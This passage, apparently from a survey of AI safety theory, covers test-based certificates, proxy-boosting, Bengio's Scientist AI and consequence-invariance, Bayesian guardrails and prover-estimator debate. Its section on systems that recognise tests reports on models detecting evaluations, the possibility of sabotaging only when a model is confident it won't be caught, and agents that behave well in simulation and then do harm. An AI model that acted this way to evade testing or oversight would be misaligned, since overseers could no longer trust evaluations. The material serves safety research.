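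### Passing every test

It takes far fewer requirements to show that serious violations are uncommon. The testers draw n requirements from 𝒯 and k fresh examples for each, and accept the system only if its measured average loss is within the threshold every time. Suppose they want to rule out, with δ = 1%, that the system exceeds the threshold by more than a margin γ = 0.1 on more than ε = 1% of requirements. The theorem asks for

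k = ln 2/(2γ²) = 35 examples per requirement

n = 2 ln(1/δ)/ε = 922 requirements

after rounding up, or 32,270 examples in total.

If the system exceeds a requirement's threshold by more than 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that 35 examples reveal the violation with probability at least 50%. If the system exceeds more than 1% of the thresholds by this much, each randomly drawn requirement has at least a 0.5% chance of revealing a violation. The chance that the system passes all 922 is then at most 0.995⁹²², or about 1%. The argument requires the system to be fixed before the testers draw the requirements, but it holds for systems of any size or design.

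This 1% is not the probability that a system that passes is bad. If nearly all the systems a developer submits are bad, most of those that pass may be bad too.

The test can also reject good systems. Suppose every requirement allows failure on 10% of examples and a system fails on only 2%. With 35 examples, four failures are enough to fail a requirement, which happens by chance about once in 200 requirements. Over 922 requirements, this system almost always fails at least one. More examples per requirement solve the problem, and they also reduce the number of requirements:

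| Examples per requirement | Requirements | Total examples | Chance that the good system passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 922 | 32,270 | about 1% |
| 100 | 533 | 53,300 | over 99% |
| 230 | 466 | 107,180 | over 99.9% |

All three designs give the same certificate. The second is probably best in practice, because writing a good new requirement is usually harder than collecting more examples for an old one.

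### Rare but decisive requirements

The certificate does not limit how badly the system can violate the remaining 1% of requirements. If the population has 1,000 equally likely requirements, a system could fail completely on ten of them and still satisfy the certificate. One of those ten might be "never disable the monitoring software", and 922 random draws have a 40% chance of missing any particular requirement. Testers should therefore include every requirement they know to be critical, and accept the system only if it passes each one.

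A margin of 0.1 is also much too large when a failure would be catastrophic. With γ = 0.001, the formula gives about 347,000 examples per requirement, or 320 million in total. Testing takes fewer examples if the threshold is zero, so that a single failure rejects the system. Then 693 examples per requirement reveal a failure rate above 0.1% with probability at least 50%, and the total is about 640,000.

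If nobody thought to include a decisive requirement in the population, more examples will not help. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call constructing a faithful 𝒯 an open problem. A long list of requirements can consist mostly of near-duplicates, and each requirement's probability determines how much it counts. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could propose requirements and search for missing ones, but it may miss the same ones as the system under test. A poor choice of 𝒯 would bring back the problem of an imperfect reward, which has its own theorems.

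### Training on many requirements at once

Another theorem in *Alignment via Generalization* concerns training. It describes a procedure called proxy-boosting, which repeats ordinary training with changing weights:

1. Give all n training requirements the same weight.
2. Train a model to minimise the weighted average of their losses.
3. Measure the model on fresh examples of each requirement, and increase the weight of the requirements it violates.
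4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B models. For each task in use, pick one of the B models at random.

Step 3 reuses the multiplicative-weights method, with requirements in place of actions. Because that method has low regret, the average excess over the threshold on the worst requirement is at most slightly larger than the weighted average excess in the training runs. If the weighted average is at least ρ below the thresholds in every run, every requirement is met on average across the models.

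The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is realizability with a margin, meaning that some single model meets almost every requirement with at least γ to spare. The second is that training is reliable, so that for any weights it finds a model whose weighted loss is within ξ of the best possible, where ξ is smaller than γ. Nobody has proved the second assumption for deep networks, but the proof uses only its consequence, that each model's weighted loss is at least ρ = γ − ξ below the thresholds. A developer can estimate this gap on fresh examples after each run.

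The number of runs is the main obstacle. With one fresh example per requirement after each run, the theorem asks for

B ≥ 32 ln((n + 1)/δ)/ρ²

For 100 requirements, δ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, this is about 29,500 training runs. The theorem's general formula allows 2,000 runs instead, with 181 fresh examples per requirement after each run. Even 2,000 runs is far too many for a large language model if every run starts from scratch.

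The guarantee also covers only the average over the B models. Suppose a requirement allows failure on 20% of examples. If one model in ten always fails it and the others never do, the average failure rate is 10%, so the collection meets the requirement. Some users would still get the model that always fails.

### From training requirements to unseen ones

Proxy-boosting shows how to meet the requirements on a list, but not that success on the list carries over to other requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call this the principal question left open. An elementary bound exists when the number of possible models is finite. If a model meets all n training requirements, it violates at most a fraction ε of the population, with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as

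n ≥ (ln(number of possible models) + ln(1/δ))/ε

A network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings. For ε = 0.01, the bound is then about 1.1 trillion training requirements, compared with 922 new ones for the test. Training needs more because it can search all the settings for one that happens to fit the list, while the test examines only one model, chosen before the new requirements are drawn.

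Real networks often generalise much better than such bounds suggest, so training on a few thousand requirements might well be enough. At present, though, the only way to find out is to test the trained system on new requirements.

### Using the test more than once

A developer whose system fails the test will usually change it and try again. Suppose 100 bad systems take the test in turn, each with 922 newly drawn requirements. Each passes with probability at most 1%, but the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 63%. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) describes two standard remedies for problems of this kind: learning and testing on separate data, and correcting for the number of tests. With the second remedy, setting δ to 0.01% for each attempt keeps the total risk over 100 attempts to at most 1%. This only doubles the number of requirements per attempt, to 1,843, because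 that number depends on the logarithm of δ.

The developer can even use the same 1,843 requirements for all 100 attempts if they learn only that each system failed. The test results then affect each new system only by showing that all the earlier ones failed, so the developer could have chosen all 100 systems in advance, and the correction still works. But if the developer sees which requirements a system failed and uses them to improve it, those become training requirements, and the next test needs new ones.

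### Systems that recognise tests

All of these certificates assume that the system behaves the same way in the test as in use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, studied systems whose behaviour depends on a trigger that is rare in tests but common in use. Such a system need not be deceptive. For example, a self-driving car that handles snow badly can pass tests that include little snow and then go to a customer in a snowy region. If the trigger occurs in one test input in a million, the 32,270 examples above have only a 3% chance of including it.

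For a language model, the trigger could be any sign that a conversation is real. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether records of conversations and coding sessions came from tests or real use. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test record as more likely to be a test 76% of the time, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, would do so 89% of the time. In every family of closed models they compared, the newest model did best.

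A model that can recognise a test does not necessarily behave differently in one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes mixed evidence. In one study, adding or removing thoughts about being in a test changed how often models took covert actions, but in another, similar changes had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator has already declined to give a verdict on one frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

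More realistic tests are a partial remedy. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built a simulated workplace in which a model helps with research at an AI company. When the tasks came from real coding sessions, the models could hardly tell the simulation from the real sessions, and the best was right only 62% of the time. But they could recognise the scenarios that gave them a chance to sabotage safety research. This may be unavoidable, because such high-stakes situations are rare in ordinary use. The researchers found no sabotage by any of the four models, but they caution that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident it won't be caught.

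Tests would protect much better against harm if models could not recognise them. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) describes an agent that developers deploy only if it behaves well in simulation, and that cannot tell simulation from reality. Suppose there are nine simulations before one real decision, and the agent does not remember the earlier ones. It must then misbehave with the same probability p every time, so its chance of passing all nine and then doing harm is (1 − p)⁹p, which is at most 3.9%, when p is 10%. An agent that recognises the simulations can behave well in all of them and then do harm with certainty. Even a perfectly realistic test limits only how often a system errs. The system could still make its few errors where they do the most harm, a problem that research on debate addresses.

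### Testing the training process

*Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models* (Kalai, 2025) proposes testing the program that trains a model instead of the model itself. Kalai would create many simulated worlds, each with its own training data, simulated people and definition of failure. Failure could mean anything from unfair decisions to an AI takeover. The same program would train a model in each world, and the simulation would then continue to show how the model behaved. Unlike a test in the real world, a simulation can run until a disaster happens.

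If testers draw 459 worlds independently from a fixed distribution and see no failures, they can be 99% confident that the process fails in at most 1% of worlds from that distribution. Like any certificate for a training procedure, this one covers the average run, not each model. Each world also requires a complete training run, and Kalai acknowledges that the method must become more efficient to be practical.

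The result applies to the real world only if the real world is a plausible draw from the same distribution as the simulations. If no kind of world is more than ten times as likely in reality as in the simulations, the 1% limit becomes 10%. If the factor is 100, the limit becomes 100%, which is uninformative. Nobody can measure this factor, because there is only one real world. Kalai argues that a broad range of simulations is still better than a single one that tries to match reality and may get it wrong.

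The approach might also make tests harder to recognise, since a model trained inside a simulated world has had no exposure to the real one. But the simulated worlds would have to be rich enough to produce models as capable as those trained in the real world, or the failures that come with greater capability would not appear.

Evaluators can also examine real training runs. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes giving outside evaluators access to these runs to check, for example, whether training rewards a model for exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task. They would also assess whether a company's alignment methods are likely to work on its next, more capable models. Such an assessment can find faults in the training process, but it cannot put a limit on the process's probability of failure because the runs are not a random sample from any distribution of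 worlds.

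## Training a predictor without rewarding the effects of its predictions

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* contains a theorem that, under certain conditions, puts an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous model. The model only makes predictions, and its training never rewards it for their effects. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, led the team that wrote the paper at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal.

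An AI that only answers questions can still cause harm, because people act on its answers. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) considers an "oracle", an AI that can affect the world only through what it tells people. If its goal is to escape and it knows enough, it could choose answers that persuade people to release it. One of the paper's remedies is to let the oracle choose only from a short list of answers believed to be safe. Bengio's team instead want to train a predictor that has no goal.

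### Blocking actions that might do harm

The project grew out of a rule for blocking dangerous actions. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio proposed keeping every hypothesis that is plausible given the data and rejecting an action if any of them predicts major harm. If the true hypothesis is among them, the rule blocks every action that this hypothesis predicts will do major harm. Keeping a false hypothesis only makes the system too cautious. Missing a plausible one is more serious, because the system may then be confident that a harmful action is safe.

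*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) turned this rule into theorems. Suppose three theories have posterior probabilities of 70%, 29% and 1%, and an action's chance of doing harm under them is 0.1%, 0.2% and 60%, respectively. The weighted average is 0.7%, so a guardrail that blocks actions when this average exceeds 1% would allow the action. A guardrail that uses the most pessimistic plausible theory would block it.

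In their main theorem, theories are ranked from most to least probable, and a theory is "plausible" if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for all actions, the true probability of harm is at most the highest estimate from a plausible theory.

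With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior, and so never below α, as in the proof for Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent. The combined posterior in the definition is at most 1, so any theory with a posterior of at least α is plausible. The true theory is therefore always plausible, with the same probability. This holds even if the data are not independent, which matters because an agent's actions affect what it observes next.

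If the data are independent draws from one distribution, the guardrail can use a single theory, the one with the highest product of posterior and predicted harm. Once the true theory has the highest posterior, the chosen theory must predict at least as much harm as the true one, because its product is at least as high and its posterior is no higher. The true theory eventually reaches the highest posterior with probability 1, but the theorem gives no time bound, so the guarantee is asymptotic.

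The rule can also protect the records from which the system learns about harm. Suppose one theory predicts actual harm and another predicts only recorded harm. As long as the records are accurate, both theories fit them equally well, so both remain plausible if α is small enough. If the first theory also counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering.

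Bengio and colleagues tested several guardrails in a simulated game with ten actions. Each action's average reward depends on a hidden list of ten zeros and ones, and a reward above a certain limit causes an explosion that ends the game. All 1,024 possible lists are equally probable at the start, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005. With α near zero, as the guarantee requires, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which prevented explosions but kept rewards low. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were common. With α in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the weighted average.

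Small risks also added up over a game. Even a guardrail that knew the true theory allowed many explosions when it accepted a 10% risk per action, because 25 actions at that risk cause an explosion 93% of the time.

All these theorems assume an exact posterior. In practice, a neural network would have to estimate it, and the agent might learn to exploit the network's errors. The 2026 paper addresses the further danger that the network's errors form a pattern that serves some goal.

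### Scientist AI

Most current models learn first to imitate human writing and then to win people's approval. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), both stages can give a system goals that nobody intended, because human writing expresses human drives and a system can win approval by flattery or deception. LawZero calls its alternative Scientist AI. The idea behind it, Bengio told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, is that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety."

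The first step is to label each record in the data as either a factual observation, such as a measurement or a proved theorem, or a communication act, meaning that someone said something. For example, the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward becomes a record that the Flat Earth Society said so in 2025. That record is true even though the claim is false, so the predictor can learn from it without treating the claim as fact.

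The predictor, Q, receives a question (x, y) and returns the probability that y is true if x is. A second component, the Explainer, proposes explanations for the data. When a record contains a claim, one of these explanations must be that the claim is true. If a thousand authors write that a compound is toxic, its toxicity would explain all thousand statements. Training therefore adjusts the predictor's probability that the compound is toxic, and users can ask for that probability directly instead of asking what people would say.

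Training minimises a loss J, which is zero only when Q equals the posterior Pₙ given the dataset's n records. The dataset stays fixed throughout a training run. Developers may not reward or select a predictor for the actual or expected effects of its answers. Without this rule, training could favour manipulation. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can cause the withdrawals that make it fail, so a predictor trained on such outcomes could score well by causing events that are easy to predict. Developers can add what happened after deployment to a later dataset, but only as ordinary records for a new run.

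Finally, a guardrail checks each answer before release. Designers specify a harmful event H, and the guardrail uses Q to estimate the probability of H if the answer is released and if it is not. It withholds the answer if release would raise the log-odds of H, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p, by more than a set amount. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% adds 0.69 to the log-odds, more than the 0.41 added by a rise from 50% to 60%. Any searching, planning or tool use happens in separate code, which people can audit.

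### Relabelling the future

The ban on rewarding effects is a rule about training code. Its mathematical counterpart, consequence-invariance, uses relabellings of the future. A relabelling σ is a reversible map from possible worlds to possible worlds, where each world has a complete past and future. It leaves each world's past unchanged and sends every event to an event with the same prior probability. For instance, σ might swap heads and tails in a fair coin toss next year. If y is "the coin lands heads", then σy is "the coin lands tails".

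Let σQ be the predictor that answers each question (x, y) as Q answers (σx, σy). Bengio's team define the property at three levels:

- A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if Q(σy | σx) = Q(y | x) for every relabelling σ and every question (x, y).
- A training objective J is consequence-invariant if J(σQ) = J(Q) for every σ and Q.
- A training process is consequence-invariant if a step from σQ to σQ′ is always as probable as a step from Q to Q′.

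The exact posterior has this property. If P₀ is the prior and D is the dataset, then

Pₙ(σy | σx) = P₀(σx and σy and D) / P₀(σx and D) = P₀(x and y and D) / P₀(x and D) = Pₙ(y | x)

The middle step holds because D belongs to the past, which σ leaves unchanged, and because σ preserves prior probabilities.

An objective that rewards outcomes is not invariant, at least in simple cases. Suppose two predictors are equally accurate, but people's reactions to the first make a coin more likely to land heads, and their reactions to the second make tails more likely. An objective that rewards heads would score the first predictor higher, but would have to reverse that ranking after σ swaps heads and tails. An invariant objective gives each predictor the same score before and after the swap, so its ranking cannot reverse. The paper argues for this but does not formally prove it.

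A predictor can be consequence-invariant without being accurate, for example by answering 50% to every question. An untrained network is almost certainly not consequence-invariant, because its random errors favour some outcomes over others. The paper therefore requires consequence-invariance of the training process, not of every predictor produced during training.

A random walk illustrates the steering that the property can prevent. A marker starts at 0 and moves one step left or right at a time. Before each step, the predictor publishes the probability of a step to the right. If the published probability is between 25% and 75%, it becomes the real probability, so every forecast in this range is correct. A predictor could steer the marker to position 5 by publishing 75% whenever the marker is to the left of 5 and 25% whenever it is to the right. All its forecasts would be accurate, so accuracy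 alone does not prevent steering.

Now let σ swap left and right in all future steps and forecasts. An invariant predictor must satisfy

Q(right, at position z) = 1 − Q(right, at position −z)

At position 0, this means publishing exactly 50%, but the steering predictor publishes 75%. So no invariant predictor can steer the marker to 5 from every position.

The paper states two limits to this protection. The property allows a predictor that always steers the marker back to 0, because that predictor is its own mirror image. It also allows a predictor with two mirror-image targets, such as 5 and −5, which can steer the marker the rest of the way to 5 if chance takes it to 3. More generally, the protection depends on how many relabellings turn the target into a different outcome that the predictor's limited language can express, and the paper does not analyse how many there are in realistic cases.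 For example, it is hard to think of an equally probable mirror image of an AI escaping human control.

Bengio's team acknowledge that consequence-invariant training is hard to test or certify from a system's answers alone. It may be possible to prove it from the definition of the training process. The objective is invariant if it averages the losses on individual questions with weights that σ does not change. The update rule can still break the symmetry, although the paper treats the condition on the objective as enough for the whole training process. If a network's design makes some questions easier to learn than their mirror images, gradient descent will treat the two differently even when the loss does not. The exact relation between the formal property and the rule about training code is also still open.

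### The bound on dangerous predictors

The main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. Designers choose the harmful event H and a limit on the acceptable risk. A predictor is dangerous if releasing its answers through the guardrail, over the whole period of use, raises the log-odds of H by more than this limit compared with never releasing any answer. The definition uses log-odds under the posterior Pₙ, so a predictor that causes H does not count as dangerous if the increase under Pₙ stays within the limit.

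To state the theorem, divide the possible values of the loss into bands of equal width. When developers create a network, they set its parameters at random, so before training there is some fraction of dangerous predictors within each band. R_shell is the largest of these fractions. The theorem then requires a condition called no large enrichment. There must be a number C_bad such that, at every step of training and in every band, the fraction of dangerous predictors is at most C_bad times what it was in that band before training. The conclusion is that, at every step,

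P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

To prove this, we write the left-hand side as a sum over all bands. Each term is the probability that the predictor is in the band times the probability that it is dangerous if it is there. By the condition, the probability of danger within each band is at most C_bad × R_shell. The band probabilities add up to 1, so the sum is also at most C_bad × R_shell.

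The bound covers predictors that training passes through on the way to the posterior, as well as the final one. It applies to each step separately, so if developers deploy 100 versions from the same run, the chance that at least one is dangerous could be up to 100 times the bound.

Nobody knows the real value of either factor. These invented numbers show when the bound would be useful:

| R_shell | C_bad | Bound on the probability of a dangerous predictor |
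|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | 1,000 | one in a billion |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,000,000 | 100%, which gives no information |
| 0.3 | 10 | above 100%, which gives no information |

R_shell could realistically be large, because its definition covers every band, including those with useless, untrained predictors. Suppose the predictor's job is to veto harmful actions by another AI. A network that outputs 50% for every question assigns no action a higher risk than any other, so it vetoes nothing. If 30% of untrained networks are dangerous for reasons like this, R_shell is at least 0.3. The bound then gives no information once C_bad is above about 3.3, even if dangerous predictors are extremely rare at low losses.

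An appendix to the paper avoids this problem by treating each band separately. Suppose that the loss will almost certainly be in a low band by the end of training, that one in 10¹² untrained networks in that band is dangerous, and that training multiplies that fraction by at most 1,000. The probability of a dangerous predictor is then at most one in a billion plus the small chance that the loss is still high.

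Sampling cannot show that dangerous predictors are this rare. If only one random network in 10³⁰ has a loss in the low band, a tester would have to sample about 10³⁰ networks to find one. Testers can search for dangerous predictors in other ways. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but a failed search would not confirm it.

### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

Bengio's team argue that serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. One of their examples is a predictor that acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The chatbot might have to send 100 harmful replies to each of 100 healthy users to cause them severe harm, and the guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 replies. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all.

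The paper offers this figure only as an illustration and does not assume independence. In practice, one fault can cause many errors. If one predictor in 1,000 consistently overlooked the harm that flattery can do, that fault alone could produce all 10,000 errors, and at least one predictor in 1,000 would be dangerous. The paper replies that such systematic faults must also be rare within each band, an empirical claim on which the argument depends.

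The appendix replaces the assumption of independence with a bound for each band:

P(dangerous, if the loss is in the band) ≤ exp(K + K₀ + ln N − dΨ)

The terms have the following meanings:

- d is roughly the number of independent ways in which predictors in the band can differ, and Ψ measures how much each of them contributes to making dangerous predictors rare.
- N is the number of different patterns of error that would be dangerous.
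- K₀ measures how much the random starting parameters favour dangerous predictors, compared with an idealised even spread.
- K measures how much training can favour them. It is the logarithm of the largest factor by which anything training responds to, such as the size of the gradient, could raise the probability that a predictor is dangerous.

The paper calculates Ψ only for an idealised case, in which the predictors in a band are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. Suppose m of these dimensions matter for harm, and a predictor is dangerous if those m dimensions account for at least a share v of its squared distance from the centre. The average share is m/d, which is 1% for the invented values d = 10,000 and m = 100. With these values, the fraction of dangerous predictors is at most about 10⁻⁹⁰ if v is 5%, and at most about 0.4% if v is 1.5%.

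The other terms can cancel this advantage. Bengio's team expect K and ln N to grow roughly in proportion to m. If K and ln N are both 100 and K₀ is zero, the bound for v = 5% rises from 10⁻⁹⁰ to 0.16%. If they are both 105, the bound exceeds 100%, so a rough estimate of these terms isn't enough to show that the bound is useful.

Errors in real networks are also unlikely to be spread evenly. The paper acknowledges that dangerous predictors could be common if harmful errors lie in directions where the loss hardly changes. One can even use similar counting arguments to suggest that safe parameters are rare, so the conclusion depends heavily on what is counted and how.

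### Proof, argument and assumption

The parts of the safety case have quite different kinds of support:

| Statement | Support |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The probability of a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, if no large enrichment holds |
| Dangerous predictors are rare in each loss band | Informal argument, with a calculation for an evenly spread case |
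| Training that ignores effects keeps C_bad small | Informal argument |
| Training brings the predictor close to the posterior | Assumption |
| A guardrail based on the exact posterior is safe over a whole deployment | Assumption |

The last assumption is necessary because many small risks can add up. If the guardrail allows each answer to raise the log-odds of harm by 0.01, 1,000 answers can raise them by 10. That multiplies the odds by about 22,000, which turns a chance of one in a million into about 2%. If the exact posterior exceeds the acceptable risk in this way, predictors very close to it will too. Almost every predictor in the lowest loss bands could then be dangerous, and R_shell would be close to 1.

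The paper proves that if training brings the predictor close to the posterior, unjustified confidence becomes rare, such as an answer above 95% when the posterior is below 90%. This guarantee holds only on average, so such errors could persist on unusual questions, possibly including the most dangerous ones.

### Hidden goals and hidden knowledge

A network could develop an inner optimizer, an internal process that plans toward a goal of its own, even if training never rewarded that goal. Bengio's team reply that a dangerous inner optimizer would have to show up in the Explainer's written explanations, where auditors could find it, or make a coordinated pattern of errors. The theorem covers errors from any source, including inner optimizers. But inner optimizers could make C_bad large. A network that predicts what people will do needs some ability to model planning, and training strengthens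 whatever improves its predictions. If networks that are good at modelling plans are also more likely to have goals of their own, training could make dangerous predictors much more common.

The paper answers that training has no signal that points toward the dangerous networks, so any such link would be accidental. An accidental link can still be strong. To look for one, the paper suggests comparing networks with similar losses and checking whether their gradients or other features available to training predict stand-ins for dangerous behaviour. If they do, C_bad may be large.

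LawZero also argues that the training objective directly penalises the errors that deception would require, but that penalty can be very small. Suppose safety questions make up 1% of the training weight, and a predictor is badly wrong on one in 10,000 of them, adding 5 to the loss each time. The average loss rises by only 0.000005. The case for safety therefore rests mainly on such patterns of error being rare.

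Another objection is that a network may contain knowledge that never appears in its answers. Researchers call the problem of extracting this knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge". In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio accepts that his approach does not fully solve this problem. He argues that people could still trust the predictor's highly confident predictions, since it might withhold knowledge but would not lie. For a guardrail, though, withheld knowledge can be as harmful as a lie. If the network has internally detected a danger but its estimate of harm stays low, the guardrail releases the answer. The theorem classifies such a predictor as dangerous if the resulting risk is high enough, but does not help anyone identify one.

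### Forecasts that change what they predict

The predictor's answers can affect the events they are about, which researchers call performative prediction. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast is below 50%, and a 90% chance if it is higher. Forecasts of 5% and 90% would then both be accurate, and a predictor that could choose between them would have a large influence on whether the bank fails.

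In Scientist AI, the predictor estimates, for each possible forecast, how likely the bank is to fail if that forecast is issued. Each of these questions has a definite answer, so the training target is unambiguous. The separate, auditable code then chooses which forecast to issue by explicit criteria, such as the lowest risk of harm.

Sometimes no forecast is consistent with its own effects. Suppose a traffic jam has an 80% chance if the forecast is below 50%, but only a 20% chance if it is higher, because drivers then avoid the road. The code can release the forecast with the smallest error, but that forecast is still off by 30 percentage points, even though the predictor correctly describes what each forecast would cause.

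### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem concerns only goals and patterns of error that arise within the predictor. It does not cover isolated accidental errors or deliberate misuse, and it does not show that agents developers build on the predictor are safe. It also applies to a single predictor, so it does not show whether several safe predictors would remain safe when they interact.

The guarantee also doesn't cover harm from a biased prior or dataset. Consequence-invariance treats two futures alike only if the prior does. If someone engineers the prior or selects the data so that the honest posterior leads to harm, training toward that posterior produces a harmful system that still satisfies the definition.

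Designers also have to choose the harmful event H. The paper acknowledges that a definition of harm that could withstand a powerful system's search for loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. It argues that H only has to guide the guardrail and the analysis, because training does not reward the predictor for avoiding H. A guardrail for a capable agent would still have to withstand that agent's search for loopholes.

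A harmless predictor can also give dangerous advice. The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* gives the example of someone who asks how to cure cancer and receives a list of steps that includes building an agent to do it. The guardrail might withhold that answer, but only if nobody has removed it and it predicts the harm.

Competition is a more practical difficulty. Useful AI systems often have to run experiments, use tools and adapt to the results. Bengio's team would put these activities in the auditable code around the predictor. If a developer instead trains the predictor itself on the results of its actions, the system may become more useful, but the guarantee no longer applies. The design also rules out starting from an existing language model, so a competitive version would need its own expensive training run.

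LawZero plans to use Scientist AI as a guardrail for other companies' agents, among other things. A guardrail has to understand an agent's actions well enough to predict harm, but it doesn't need all the agent's skills. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still under development.

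## Training by debate and by interactive proof

Bengio's team try to build a predictor that gains nothing from its influence on people. Debate instead rewards AI systems for winning an argument in front of a human judge, and relies on rules that make honesty the best way to win. The case for its safety depends on two claims. The first is that training brings the systems close to an equilibrium of the debate game. The second is that at such an equilibrium, the system that answers questions is honest, meaning that nearly all its answers are correct. The theorems about debate mostly concern the second claim.

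### Debate before a limited judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue over an answer, a person decides who won, and training rewards the winner. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that writes a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value, and the first AI defends the function by tracing it step by step. The opponent then disputes one step, which depends on the version of a library the company uses. A person can look up the version without reading the rest of the code.

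Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem, makes this idea precise. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that a computation of a million steps ends in "yes". She writes down what the computer's memory would contain halfway through. If her claim is false, at least one of the two halves contains an error, and her opponent, Bob, picks a half that does. Alice then writes down the memory's contents at the midpoint of that half, and they repeat the process. After 20 rounds the judge has only one step to check, and 40 rounds are enough for a trillion steps.

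If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the problems a judge can settle in this way are exactly those in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Cross-examination, which penalizes debaters for contradicting themselves, extends the result to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs can be exponentially long.

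These theorems assume that debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) warns against concluding from them that people could supervise any AI that solves problems in PSPACE. The paper argues that research on supervising stronger systems should focus on learning, because a winning strategy is useless if training cannot find it.

### A flaw that nobody can find

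In the example with a million steps, Bob has to know which half contains the error. A dishonest Alice can exploit this by breaking an easy question into subclaims so hard that Bob cannot tell which one is false, even if he knows that one of them is. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it had appeared in experiments with human debaters.

Suppose a number with 600 digits is the product of two primes with 300 digits each. A standard test quickly shows that the number is not prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims it is prime anyway. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob has to pick the range that does contain one, and Alice then divides that range into ten again. After about 300 rounds, a single number is left, which the judge can check. If Bob has to guess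 every time, his chance of exposing her is about 1 in 10³⁰⁰.

An earlier remedy, doubly-efficient debate (2024), requires Alice to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The program's author would then have to document why every part of the code works, which gives up the main advantage of debate.

### The prover-estimator protocol

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed Bob's task. He no longer has to find the flaw, only to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice is now the "prover" and Bob the "estimator", and they follow these rules:

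1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and Alice gets a small reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She also breaks the question into q subclaims whose answers determine the answer to the question.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims. A random draw from these probabilities implies a new yes (1) or no (0) to the question.
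4. If Alice said "too low", her reward is proportional to this new answer minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", the sign is reversed, and if she said "about right", the reward is zero.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it, starting from the probability Bob has just given it.
6. After d levels, a person judges the last subclaim, and this judgment takes the place of the random draw.

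The game between Alice and Bob is zero-sum. The possible rewards grow by a factor of ρ with each stage, from 1/ρ^(d+1) at the start to 1 for the human judgment.

Bob can now answer the argument about primes by admitting that he doesn't know which of the ten ranges contains a factor. He is certain that one does, so he gives each range a 90% chance of containing none. These probabilities are consistent with his view that the number is not prime, so comparing them doesn't help Alice. The range she picks probably contains no factor, in which case his estimate is off by 10 percentage points. If she divides that range into ten, his estimates for the new ranges are off by only one point, and the error shrinks further with each division.

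An honest Alice must also be able to beat a dishonest Bob, which requires stability. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. Suppose the question is whether most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. Reversing the majority takes errors in a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the drug, a single error reverses the majority, so ρ is 50.

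For example, suppose ρ = 4 and there is one level of subclaims, so the three possible rewards are 1/16, 1/4 and 1. The true answer is yes, but Bob says 20%, an error of 0.8 that saves him 0.8/16 = 0.05 at the start. Suppose his largest error on any subclaim is then 0.1. By stability, his new probabilities imply an answer that is off by at most 0.4, so Alice earns at least (0.8 − 0.4)/4 = 0.1 on average from the inconsistency. She then picks the subclaim with the largest error and earns another 0.1 from the human judgment. Bob therefore loses at least 0.2 after saving only 0.05.

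With the same rewards but only 50 of 99 studies in favour, Bob could be off by just 0.016 on each of those 50 and stay consistent with his 20%. Alice would earn 0.016, and Bob would gain by being dishonest.

The theorem has two halves:

- If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her decomposition is ρ-stable, honesty earns her at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does.
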